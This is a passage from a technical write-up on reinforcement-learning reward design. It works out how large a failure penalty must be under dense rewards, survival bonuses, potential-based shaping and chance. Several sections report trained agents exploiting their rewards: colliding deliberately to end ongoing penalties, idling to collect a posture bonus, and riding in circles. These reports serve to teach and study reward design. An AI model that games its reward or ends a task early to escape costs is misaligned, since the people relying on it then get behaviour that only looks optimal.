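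Dynamics are Lipschitz if the rates of change at any two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Two trajectories that start very close together then take a long time to separate. If one starts at the edge of the viability kernel and stays safe, a nearby one that is bound to fail must stay close to it for a while before failing. Massiani and colleagues remark that Lipschitz dynamics therefore conflict with an upper limit on the time to failure.

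The conflict depends on the last safe trajectory keeping some distance from failure. The braking car described earlier is an exception because, with just enough room to brake, it stops almost touching the pedestrian, and a very slightly different trajectory can end in a collision. Its delay is never more than four seconds, even though its motion under braking is smooth.

The proof fails for systems like the pendulum because it needs a gap in value between the best doomed state and the worst viable one. Just beyond the balancing angle, the penalty is so far in the future that the state is worth almost as much as the one at the balancing angle. Raising p doesn't create a gap, because the larger penalty barely lowers the value of doomed states even closer to that angle.

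Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning and optimal control*, prove that the value function of any fixed policy has no jumps if nearby trajectories separate at most exponentially and a small change of state causes only a proportionally small change in reward. The theorem doesn't cover a penalty that switches on abruptly at failure, but it shows how smooth motion rules out jumps from other sources.

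A value function can be extremely steep without having any jumps. In one of Harder and Peitz's examples, the state is a number x between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and each step raises x to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5 and γ = 0.99, a state that starts at 1 stays there and has a value of 100, while one that starts at 0.999 drifts toward 0 and has a value of about 15. An engineer who computed the values at intervals of 0.001 could easily mistake this difference for a jump.

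Without a gap between the values of the best doomed state and the worst viable one, comparing them can't establish safety, though an optimal policy may still avoid failure. Massiani and colleagues say that Lipschitz systems need conditions beyond value comparisons, and they leave deriving those conditions as an open problem.

They also suggest replacing the smooth model with a hybrid one, which combines continuous motion with abrupt switches. In the shelf example, the robot falls at full speed however slightly it has crossed the ledge, and it always hits the ground after the same time T, which restores the upper limit. They consider a smooth model useful for controlling a robot well inside the viability kernel but often inaccurate at the kernel's edge.

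Their main example is a standard model of two-legged walking, which treats the body as an inverted pendulum. In this model, each additional step lets the robot recover from a slightly larger disturbance, but the gain shrinks with every step. The robot therefore needs infinitely many steps to stop from some states, and takes infinitely many steps to fall from others where the fall is already unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues reply that, according to numerical studies of this and similar models, a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. They add that experience with real robots is consistent with this, and that observations suggest the same of people. However, this evidence is about how quickly a walker can recover, and doesn't directly measure how long an unavoidable fall can take.

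By analogy, a landing honeybee keeps its speed proportional to its remaining distance from the surface, so the equation for its path predicts that it never arrives. Real bees land because their extended legs touch the surface while their bodies are still above it.

Dividing the states into a finite grid also guarantees an upper limit on the delay before failure, as Massiani and colleagues note for a simulated satellite, but the limit may be too high to help in choosing a penalty. If the longest doomed path on a grid lasted 1,000 steps, a penalty at the end of it would need to be more than 10⁴⁵ times as large as an immediate one to have the same effect at γ = 0.9.

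## When dense rewards raise the threshold and when they lower it

An agent rewarded only for success may never succeed by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often use dense rewards, such as a small reward for every step toward the goal. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that must reach a small target in a large workspace. The robot failed to learn the task from a reward for success alone, but learned it from a denser one.

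Dense rewards can change how large the failure penalty has to be by making failing more or less attractive compared with staying safe. Their effect depends on which states and actions carry the rewards and on whether the rewards are positive or negative. The threshold can stay at zero even with a reward at every step, and a single badly placed reward can raise it a lot.

### Sparse and dense versions of the two-path task

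In the earlier two-path task, γ = 0.9 and the agent fails five steps after choosing the doomed path. Suppose the only reward is for success, which lies somewhere along the safe path. If the agent can reach it, the safe path is worth more than zero and the doomed path is worth zero, so no penalty is needed. If the agent can't reach it, both paths are worth zero before the penalty, and any positive penalty makes the safe path better.

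The table shows what happens when the designer adds a reward or a charge of 1 at every step of one path or both.

| Reward per step on the doomed path | Reward per step on the safe path | Penalty threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (any positive penalty is enough) |
| 1 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 0 | −1 | 16.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 23.9 |
| 0 | 1 | no penalty needed |
| −1 | 0 | no penalty needed |

Moving a reward of 1 per step from the doomed path to the safe path removes the need for a penalty, although the reward is at least as dense as before. Replacing that reward with a reward of −1 per step on the safe path raises the threshold to 16.9. The threshold depends on the difference between the two returns, so the effects add. Rewarding the doomed path and giving the safe path a negative reward requires a penalty of 6.9 + 16.9, or about 23.9 when the terms are added before rounding. The negative reward has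 the larger effect because it continues indefinitely.

A sparse reward can also require a large penalty if success lies on the doomed path. Suppose the agent's only reward is 10, earned on the last step before it fails. The penalty comes one step later, so it has to exceed 10/0.9, or about 11.1, compared with 6.9 when the doomed path gives a reward of 1 at every step. A designer could create such a task by rewarding the braking car described earlier for crossing at full speed a line 10 metres before the pedestrian. Massiani and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that success involves only viable states.

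### Benign rewards

Massiani and colleagues sort changes to the reward into three kinds: benign rewards, positive rewards outside the viability kernel, and negative rewards inside it. Benign rewards are positive in viable states or negative in doomed and failed ones. According to the paper, adding them never raises the required penalty and may lower it.

The terms of their bound suggest why. Positive rewards in viable states can raise W, the best safe return from the worst viable state, and K, the lowest reward for an action that stays in the kernel. Negative rewards in doomed states can lower D, the highest reward available in any doomed state. Each change reduces the required penalty.

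The difficulty is L, the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead to a viable state. The agent is still in a viable state when it takes the action that leaves the kernel, so a positive reward for that action meets the definition of a benign reward but still encourages failure. Massiani and colleagues later called the set of such state-action pairs the critical set.

If every reward in the two-path task is zero and the designer adds a reward of 1 for the action that starts down the doomed path, the threshold rises from 0 to 1/0.59, or about 1.7. If failure came twenty steps after the choice instead of five, the threshold would rise to about 8.2. A bonus for driving forward also raises the threshold for a robot at the edge of a platform, because the robot earns the bonus for driving over the edge but not for backing away.

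The claim therefore needs a narrower definition of "benign" when the reward depends on the action. A positive reward is benign if the agent earns it only for actions that keep it in the kernel, and a negative reward is benign if it applies only to actions that don't. Adding a benign reward then can't increase what the agent gains by leaving or reduce what it gains by staying.

If the reward depends only on the state and failure ends the run, the original claim is correct for the true threshold. A safe policy can copy a failing one up to the last viable state. Both collect the same bonuses until then, and only the safe policy can collect more afterward. This argument doesn't hold if the agent can recover after failing, because recovery might take it to a viable state with a large bonus sooner than it could get there safely.

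Even for rewards that depend only on the state, the sufficient bound can rise while the true threshold stays the same. Suppose the agent in the two-path task earns 1 in its starting state, whichever path it chooses, and nothing afterward. L becomes 1, but K and W stay at 0 because the later steps on the safe path earn nothing. The bound rises from 0 to about 1.7, although any positive penalty is still enough. This doesn't happen with the continuous-time bound, which has no L or K.

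Benign rewards may still distract the agent from its task. In an earlier version of the two-path task, the safe path led to a goal after ten steps and was worth about 3.49. If the designer adds a resting place where the agent earns 0.5 per step forever, resting is worth 5, so the optimal policy is to rest and never go to the goal. Massiani and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated hopping robot that earned rewards for moving forward and for keeping a healthy posture. When they gave more weight to random actions, some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected only the posture reward.

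### Positive rewards in doomed states

A reward for speed, height or closeness to a target often doesn't depend on whether the agent can still avoid failure. The sprinting robot in the opening example earns 5 per step even after a fall has become unavoidable. Such rewards raise D and usually L.

In the two-path task, a reward of 1 at every step of the doomed path adds 6.2 to the bound through D and 1.7 through L, for the total of 7.9 found earlier. A single reward of 1 raises the true threshold by 1.7 if it comes from the action that leaves the kernel, but by 1.1 if it comes on the last step before failure. The earlier reward is worth more to the agent when it chooses, while the penalty is equally far away in both cases.

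*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses rewards of this kind to train a car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends. At every step, the robot earns rewards for its speed, its turning rate and its movement toward the exit. It loses 100 for a minor collision and 500 for a crash. The designers made these penalties far larger than anything the robot could gain from the movement rewards.

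Whether such a margin is wide enough depends on the delay before failure. If movement earns 3 per step, staying safe earns nothing and γ is 0.99, a penalty of 100 is enough for unavoidable failures up to 28 steps away, and a penalty of 500 is enough for those up to 97 steps away. Both margins are probably generous for a slow robot near a wall, but much less so for a vehicle with a long stopping distance. Designers rarely have a formula for the required penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes finding a computable lower bound for it as a significant challenge.

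### Negative rewards in viable states

Negative rewards for time, energy or distance from the goal are also common, and the agent usually receives them while it is safe. They lower K and W. In the two-path task, subtracting 1 from the reward at each step on the safe path adds 1.7 to the bound through K and 15.2 through W. The total, 16.9, equals the true threshold.

The effect through W depends on how long the per-step penalty lasts. If the penalty stops when the agent reaches a goal, the threshold is 4.6 for a goal three steps away and 11.0 for one ten steps away, instead of 16.9. A per-step penalty that is harmless near the goal can therefore make failure optimal for an agent that starts far from it.

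Trained agents have learned to fail early when failure ends an ongoing penalty. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, a penalty of 0.0001 for acceleration reduced the robot's average acceleration by up to 12 per cent, with no significant effect on its overall performance. With a larger acceleration penalty, the robot learned to collide immediately, which ended the run and stopped further penalties.

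*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports the same problem with simulated agents that meet in a narrow hallway. One agent sometimes has to back up to let another pass, and it loses reward for using energy and for moving away from its goal. When the collision penalty was too small, agents collided to avoid these losses. Raising the penalty made them keep so far from obstacles that they might not enter the hallway at all. The designers instead gave every agent that was still running a reward of at least 0.01 per step, so that surviving never lowered its total reward.

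A negative reward in viable states raises the threshold only if it reduces the best safe return by more than it reduces the return from failing. A negative reward on a stretch of road that leads only to a cliff can lower the threshold, because a driver who stays off that stretch never receives it. If the driver may start on that stretch, the negative reward doesn't lower the threshold for those starts, because turning back also incurs a negative reward.

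### The satellite experiment

Massiani and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards on a simplified model of a satellite. The state consists of the satellite's distance x from the body it orbits and its velocity toward or away from that body. A thruster applies an acceleration u between −1 and 1, and the total outward acceleration is

−10/x² + 0.01x + u.

The first term is gravity, and the second is the outward effect of the satellite's rotation. They balance at x = 10, so a satellite at rest there needs no thrust to stay. It fails if x falls to 1, where it crashes, or rises to 15, where it moves out of radio range.

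The thruster setting stays fixed for one second at a time. Massiani and colleagues divided the states into a grid of 401 distances and 301 velocities, or about 120,000 points. They used value iteration, which repeatedly updates each point's value from the values of the points the satellite can reach next, until the values settle. The discount factor was 0.6, which gives a planning horizon of only about two seconds.

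With a reward of 1 at the balance point and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. The satellite can reach the balance point from every viable state, so discounted reward spreads back over the whole viability kernel, while the penalty spreads back only over doomed states. Any positive penalty was also enough when the reward was zero everywhere.

Massiani and colleagues then tried two denser rewards that a designer might use as substitutes for the sparse one.

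| Reward | Reward per step | Penalty required |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 at the balance point, otherwise 0 | any positive penalty |
| Based on position | 1 within a distance of 1 from the balance point, otherwise 0 | about 111 |
| Based on velocity and effort | −1 at a speed of 2 or more, and always −u² for thrust | about 136 |

The position-based reward ignores velocity, so the satellite can earn it in doomed states. For example, a satellite at x = 10 moving outward at a speed of 5 needs a distance of more than 12 to stop, but it goes out of range after only 5. It still earns a reward of 1 as it passes through the rewarded band.

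That satellite fails within about two seconds, so a small penalty would outweigh its reward. The penalty must be much larger for satellites that take longer to fail. At a distance of about 3.1, full outward thrust just balances gravity. A satellite that leaves the rewarded band moving inward slightly too fast can use its thruster to linger near this point before it crashes, which delays the penalty and so shrinks it.

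The penalty has to be large mostly because of discounting. In the sparse version, with a penalty of 1, the values of the slowest-failing states imply that less than 1 per cent of the penalty remained after discounting. At that rate, a penalty of 111 has a discounted value of about 1 or less in those states, roughly the reward for a single step in the band.

The velocity-and-effort reward has the opposite fault, because it penalizes the braking that keeps the satellite in range. Suppose the satellite is at x = 10 and moving outward at a speed of 3, just slow enough to stop in time. Full braking deducts 2 from the reward in the first second, 1 for speed and 1 for thrust, and the satellite has to keep braking after that. Coasting deducts only 1 per second, and the deductions end after about two seconds, when the satellite goes out of range, so coasting is better unless there is a failure penalty.

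This reward also gives some viable states very low values. The worst possible return before the penalty is −5, from losing 2 at every step forever. At the required penalty, the cut-off between viable and doomed states was about −4.5. A cut-off at zero still identified the kernel under the position-based reward, but it selected only part of the kernel under the velocity-and-effort reward. Massiani and colleagues warn that there may be no controller that can keep the satellite inside that part.

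The penalties of 111 and 136 are for the viable states that need the largest penalty. A satellite that starts at rest at the balance point needs no penalty under either reward. Staying there earns the maximum of 1 per step under the position-based reward and loses nothing under the velocity-and-effort reward, and the satellite would have to use thrust to leave. Massiani and colleagues also applied the stricter condition that viable and doomed states have separate values, so a smaller penalty might have been enough to prevent failure.

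The difference between 111 and 136 doesn't show that penalizing viable states is worse than rewarding doomed ones. The velocity-and-effort reward can subtract up to 2 per step from the satellite's return, while the position-based reward never adds more than 1, and the two rewards differ in many other ways.

The position-based reward is easy to fix without making it sparse. Suppose the satellite earns 1 only when it is within the same band and its speed is at most 0.5. All rewarded states are then viable, and no thruster setting can take the satellite from any of them out of the kernel in the next second. The reward still covers more than a thousand grid points, but any positive penalty is enough because the satellite can't earn anything by leaving the kernel.

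### Experiments with a fixed penalty

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the penalty threshold changes as a reward becomes denser. The closest experiments keep the penalty fixed, change the other rewards and record what a trained agent does.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to move its hand to a target past two pillars that it could not observe. A collision didn't end the run. The penalty was 0.2 for every step the hand spent inside a pillar, so going straight through at full speed reduced the total reward by only about 0.2 to 0.4. Every version of the reward also penalized distance from the target and each step taken.

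The full reward included a bonus for progress toward the target, a penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar, and a penalty for rising above the pillars, which the arm never did. The proximity penalty was about 0.24 per step at 48 millimetres, 1.15 at 10 millimetres and 1.5 inside the pillar. Hao removed different parts of the reward and trained 30 agents on each version. The last column of the table shows how the agents performed when Hao widened the pillars after training, from a radius of 30 millimetres to 55.

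| Reward | Average closest distance to a pillar | Reached target without collision, original pillars | Reached target without collision, widest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| No progress bonus | 45.8 mm | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| No proximity charge | 8.4 mm | 83.6% | 7.5% |
| No proximity or height charge | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Only distance, step and collision charges | 9.7 mm | 95.3% | 9.7% |

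Removing the progress bonus made little difference, which fits the view that reward density alone is not the problem. The arm could earn the bonus for moving toward the target whether it went around a pillar or through it. But even the simplest version had a penalty at every step, so the experiment didn't test a truly sparse reward.

The proximity penalty made a large difference, even though it applies mostly in viable states. It works like the penalty on the road to the cliff, because it grows as the arm nears a collision and the arm can avoid most of it by taking a wider route. It also raised the total penalty for each step inside a pillar from 0.2 to 1.7, so part of its effect could have come from penalizing collisions more heavily.

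Hao's test of larger collision penalties makes that explanation less likely. Without the proximity charge, raising the penalty to 5 per step left the average distance at 9.9 millimetres. Raising it to 10 increased the distance to 17.3 millimetres and reduced collisions with the original pillars from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent of runs. With the widest pillars, though, only 18 per cent of runs reached the target without a collision. The theory broadly predicts this, since a penalty above the threshold makes collisions suboptimal but gives the agent no reason to keep its distance.

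The wider route was about 19 per cent longer, so the proximity penalty made the task safer but also changed it. When Hao doubled the penalty, three of ten agents failed to learn to reach the target.

In preliminary runs that did end on collision, agents trained without the proximity penalty collided every time. Hao treats this as a failure to learn. Colliding also stopped the other penalties, which probably contributed. An agent that hasn't yet found the target accumulates about 3.2 in step penalties alone over a full run of 100 steps, while the collision penalty in the main experiment was 0.2.

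*NormGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can learn social norms, compares sparse and dense rewards while keeping penalties for collisions and norm violations in place. With the sparse reward, adding these penalties cut one type of neural network's task success from 100 to 10.7 per cent on layouts it had trained on. A dense reward for progress toward the goal raised it to 39.0 per cent. For another type of network, the rates were 98.3, 16.0 and 54.7 per cent. The dense reward helped agents learn the task despite the penalties, but these success rates don't measure whether it changed the penalty needed to make violations suboptimal. The progress reward was also not potential-based, so it could have changed which policy was optimal.

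## Constant bonuses, step costs and shaping that preserves the optimal policy

For some dense rewards, a designer can calculate exactly how far the threshold moves. The simplest is a constant added at every step, such as a bonus for staying upright or a small penalty for taking time. The constant moves the threshold because failure usually ends the run, so an agent that fails stops receiving the constant while a safe agent keeps receiving it. If every run had the same length, the constant would change every policy's return equally and the threshold would stay the same.

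Suppose the designer adds c to the reward at every step. A policy that never fails gains c/(1 − γ). A policy that fails at step t gains only

c(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ) − γᵗ × c/(1 − γ).

Safe policies also gain the first term on the right. The second term has the form of a single failure penalty of c/(1 − γ), discounted from the step of failure. Adding c to every step is therefore equivalent to raising the failure penalty by c/(1 − γ), so the threshold for p falls by that amount. If c is negative, the threshold rises. In the two-path task with γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 6.9, adding 0.5 per step lowers the threshold to 1.9, and subtracting 0.5 per step raises it to 11.9.

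The bound that Thomas and colleagues derived from the range of rewards changes in the same way. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 require a one-off penalty of about 10.6. Subtracting 1 from every reward raises this by exactly 1/(1 − γ), or 100, to 110.6. Adding 1 to the original rewards instead lowers it to −89.4, so ending the run is enough of a deterrent without a penalty.

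Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved an extreme version of this for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, which they show is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. If the other rewards are never negative and the agent can still earn something, it avoids any action that means certain, immediate death. If they are all negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the other rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because the value of death stays at 0.

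The constant is hard to determine when an algorithm learns the reward function from people's choices between clips of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that if the algorithm assumes people compare the total reward in each clip, adding a constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choices, although it can change the optimal policy. The same choices therefore fit reward functions with very different penalty thresholds. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one solution, which is to treat the end of a run as the start of an endless series of steps with a reward of 0.

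### Survival bonuses

Designers of walking robots often use a constant bonus to discourage falls. In Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks, the one-legged Hopper earns 1 by default for every step in which it is "healthy", and the run ends when it isn't. At γ = 0.99, this bonus has the same effect as a failure penalty of 100. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from three of their test tasks so that the reward would not already encode the safety objective.

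The bonus also offsets penalties that would otherwise make an early fall worthwhile. In *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), a two-legged robot earns reward for imitating a reference motion and loses reward for using torque. Early in training, the robot imitates badly but still loses reward for torque, so the designers added a survival reward to discourage it from ending the run. *HuMBLE* (2026) uses a constant survival reward for the same purpose and to keep the total reward positive.

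*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a simulated rat that earns 0.2 per step for not falling and up to 0.8 more, assuming its two speed terms lie between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.99 and runs had no time limit, a rat that fell would lose bonuses worth 20. By the formula of Thomas and colleagues, that is enough to make unsafe states suboptimal if every unavoidable fall happens within 22 steps, or about two-thirds of a second. But the training runs stop after 100 steps. If the algorithm counts only rewards within the run, a rat that falls with 10 steps left loses bonuses worth only 1.9.

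Keeping rewards from going below zero also removes the incentive to end a run early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined a simulated pendulum whose controller had to minimize a running cost. Ending a run as soon as the pendulum tipped too far created a new local optimum, in which the controller tipped it over to stop the costs. The paper recommends converting costs into rewards between 0 and 1, which avoids tuning a bonus or a termination penalty, but it found that this could slow convergence. A penalty is still needed if the agent can earn more on the way to failure than by staying safe.

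LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* has a setting, on by default, that allows only positive rewards. If a program replaces negative totals with zero in this way, the designer has to subtract the failure penalty after that step, or the program will erase it.

Simulators also differ in what they give on the failing step. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), the Ant task still gives its healthy bonus of 1 on that step, the Go1 task gives nothing, and the HalfCheetah task in that paper's experiments deducts 1. These differences are small compared with a bonus of 1 per step, which is worth 100 in total at γ = 0.99.

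### Step costs and goals

In navigation tasks, the constant is usually a step cost, and reaching the goal also ends the run. The step cost then raises the threshold by less when the goal is near, as in the two-path task with a goal, because the agent stops incurring it on arrival.

Adding a bonus to such a task can make the agent avoid the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a task with a negative reward for each step until the agent reaches the goal. If the designer shifts that reward to +1, every optimal policy stays away from the goal. A separate reward for success may not prevent this. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 100 if the agent never finishes, so the agent does better by avoiding a goal that ends the run and gives a reward of 50.

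The remedy is to add c/(1 − γ) to the reward for reaching the goal, which gives the agent all its remaining bonuses at once. Then only an agent that fails misses bonuses, so the bonus acts purely as a failure penalty.

### Potential-based shaping

A constant reward doesn't guide the agent toward a goal, and rewards that do can have side effects. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

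Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ that assigns a number to each state, for example a higher one closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent therefore generally gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

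Over t steps, the agent's return is

[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ⋯

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂). This continues along the whole trajectory, so only the two ends are left:

shaped return = original return + γᵗΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, γᵗΦ(sₜ) shrinks to zero, provided that Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this theorem and its converse. Apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant, no other kind of reward for moving between states is certain to preserve the optimal policies unless the designer knows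 something about the transitions or rewards.

### What happens to the penalty at failure

If the run ends in failure at step t, the term γᵗΦ(sₜ) doesn't disappear. Let G again be the return before the penalty. The shaped return is then

G − γᵗp + γᵗΦ(failure) − Φ(s₀) = G − γᵗ[p − Φ(failure)] − Φ(s₀).

The effective penalty is p − Φ(failure), so the threshold does not change if the potential is zero at failure. If the potential there is positive, the agent keeps some of the reward it received for approaching the goal, and the designer has to raise p by Φ(failure) to compensate.

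For example, suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal and moves 1 metre per step, with γ = 0.99 and a crash penalty of 20. The potential is 10 minus the distance to the goal in metres. If the robot crashes after nine steps, 1 metre from the goal, its shaping rewards have a discounted total of 8.2 and the discounted penalty is 18.3. The net loss is about 10, so shaping has reduced the effective penalty from 20 to 11.

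| Distance from goal at crash | Effective penalty, Φ = 10 − distance | Effective penalty, Φ = −distance | Effective penalty, Φ = 0 at the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| 5 m | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| 8 m | 18 | 28 | 20 |

Suppose that, without shaping, a penalty of 12 would deter a crash at any location, and that the run continues after the robot reaches the goal. With the first potential, a penalty of 20 still deters a crash 8 metres from the goal but not a crash 1 metre from it.

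The potentials in the second and third columns differ by 10 in every state, so they give almost the same reward for each movement. But if a designer forgets to set the potential to zero at failure, the effective penalty will be too small with the second column's potential and larger than necessary with the third's. A potential that is zero at the goal and negative everywhere else is therefore safer.

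A constant bonus is a special case of this shaping. If the potential Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including failure, the extra reward at each step is c, and the effective penalty is p + c/(1 − γ), as before. If the designer instead sets the potential to zero at failure, the agent receives all its future bonuses as a lump sum when it fails, so the bonus no longer discourages failure.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed potentials at the end of a run more generally. In one example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the choice is between 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last move,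 but this doesn't help, because the states just before the end can have the same difference in potential. His solution is to treat the potential as zero wherever a run stops, even if only a time limit ends the run.

Grześ shows that, without discounting, giving all final states the same potential also preserves the optimal policy. This is not enough with discounting, because an agent that finishes sooner receives the final potential sooner. If failure and the goal both have a potential of 10 and γ is 0.99, the final potential is worth 9.5 to an agent that fails after 5 steps and 6.1 to one that reaches the goal after 50. The failure penalty, which is also discounted, has to rise by about 3.6 to offset this difference.

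*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers dropping the zero condition to speed up learning, within a procedure that still converges to an optimal policy for the original task. A designer who drops the condition without such a procedure should at least keep the potential at zero in failure states, because a positive value there directly weakens the penalty.

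The problem disappears if the failure state is absorbing and the program continues to apply the shaping there. An agent that stays in a state with a potential of 9 receives (γ − 1) × 9 at every step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is −9, which cancels what it kept. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues assigns every failure state a fixed value of −C/(1 − γ) instead of simulating these steps, so a designer who added shaping would again need a potential of zero in those states.

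### Warning the agent earlier without lowering the threshold

Potential-based shaping can still help an agent learn about danger. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, since every state's optimal value would then be zero after shaping. With a failure penalty, this potential is lower in states from which failure is unavoidable, so the agent loses reward as soon as it leaves the viability kernel.

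In the two-path task with γ = 0.9, suppose the potential is −50 in every doomed state and zero elsewhere. The agent loses 45 on the step that commits it to the doomed path, then regains 5 on each of the next three steps and 50 on the step when it fails. Discounted to the start, these amounts add up to zero, so the threshold is still 6.9. Moving the penalty itself to an earlier state lowers the threshold because the agent never regains the reward it loses there.

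### Why a bound from the range of rewards becomes too large

This shaping leaves the threshold unchanged when the potential is zero at failure, but it can make a sufficient bound much larger. Suppose the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, the potential lies between 0 and 10, and γ is 0.99. The shaping reward then ranges from −10, when the potential falls from 10 to 0, to 9.9, when it rises from 0 to 10. The shaped rewards therefore lie between −10 and 10.9.

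With a delay of 10 steps, the formula of Thomas and colleagues now gives

(20.9/0.99¹⁰ − 10.9)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 1,221.

A penalty of about 10.6, the bound for the original rewards, is still enough. The new bound is more than a hundred times as large because the formula allows for a doomed agent earning 10.9 at every step while a safe agent earns −10 forever. Neither can happen, since the potential can't keep rising or falling by 10 at every step. The formula uses only the range of rewards, so it doesn't account for the cancellation.

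If the potential changes by at most 0.5 per step, the shaped rewards range from about −0.6 to 1.5, except on the step when the agent fails. The bound is then about 82, still nearly eight times the original. The failing step can inflate the bound again, because dropping from a potential of 10 to zero gives a shaping reward of −10. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly recalculates the penalty from the lowest and highest rewards it has observed, so if it ran on shaped rewards and recorded such a step, it would set a penalty of more than 1,100.

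The bound of Massiani and colleagues can also rise. Suppose the potential in the two-path task is zero at the start and along the safe path, rises through 2, 4, 6 and 8 along the doomed path, and returns to zero at failure. The true threshold is still 6.9, but the bound rises from 7.9 to about 21 because it is calculated as if the agent earned, at every step, the highest reward available in any doomed state.

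### What to compute before and after shaping

The designer should calculate the penalty from the reward function without the potential-based part, but with any survival bonus or step charge included. If the task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the charge is 0.1 per step, and γ = 0.99 and the delay is 10 steps as before, the bound is about 20.6. Adding a potential between 0 and 10 requires no change to the penalty if the potential is zero wherever a run can end. If the program sets the potential to zero at every ending except failure, the designer should add the highest potential of any failure state, which brings the penalty to at most 30.6. Applying the formula to the rewards with the potential-based part included would give about 1,231.

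After adding the shaping, the designer can check the program by summing the discounted shaping rewards over a few completed runs, including some that end in failure. Each total should equal −Φ(s₀). A different total means the potential was not zero at the end or something else has altered the rewards. For example, a rule that replaces negative rewards with zero can remove the loss for moving away from the goal, which lets the agent gain reward by riding in circles again.

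If the shaping isn't potential-based, its terms don't cancel, and the designer has to recalculate the penalty from the full shaped reward. Even when the optimal policies are the same, training may go differently. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the agent behaves identically only if adding the same constant to the value of every action in a state doesn't change how it chooses actions.

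## How chance changes the required penalty

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safest one fails with probability q₀. A riskier one earns g more on average, leaving out the penalty, but fails with probability q₁. A penalty p costs the riskier action an extra (q₁ − q₀)p on average, so the safest action is better when

p > g/(q₁ − q₀).

If g is 10 and the riskier action fails 1 percentage point more often, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. If it fails only 0.1 points more often, the penalty has to exceed 10,000. The same rule gives the threshold of 4 in the three-state example from Kolobov and colleagues, where the risky action saved 2 and raised the chance of failure from 0 to 0.5.

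The required penalty depends only on the difference between the actions' probabilities of failure. An action that raises the risk from 0 to 1 per cent needs the same penalty as one that raises it from 50 to 51 per cent.

The rule also means that rarer failures need larger penalties. Suppose a robot can walk past a pool of lava or take a detour that lowers its reward by 2. If it slips into the lava half the time, a penalty above 4 makes the detour better. At a slip probability of 0.01 the threshold is 200, and at 0.001 it is 2,000. If the robot never slips, no penalty is needed. A designer who tests a penalty in a simulator with perfect motors can therefore miss that it is too small for a robot that sometimes slips.

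With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between them. But an agent that can adjust its risk smoothly may have no finite threshold. Suppose a robot picks a speed v between 0 and 1, earns 10v and falls with probability v². If a fall carries a penalty p, the expected return is 10v − pv², which is highest at v = 5/p for any penalty of at least 5. Raising the penalty slows the robot down but never stops it, because at low speeds the risk shrinks faster than the reward. If the probability of a fall were 0.01v instead, any penalty above 1,000 would stop it.

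### When failures come at different times

When the agent can't rule out failure, discounting can make the penalty smallest for a policy that isn't the least likely to fail. The penalty lowers a policy's expected return by p times its discounted probability of failure, which is the average of γᵗ over all runs, where t is the step of failure and runs that never fail count as zero.

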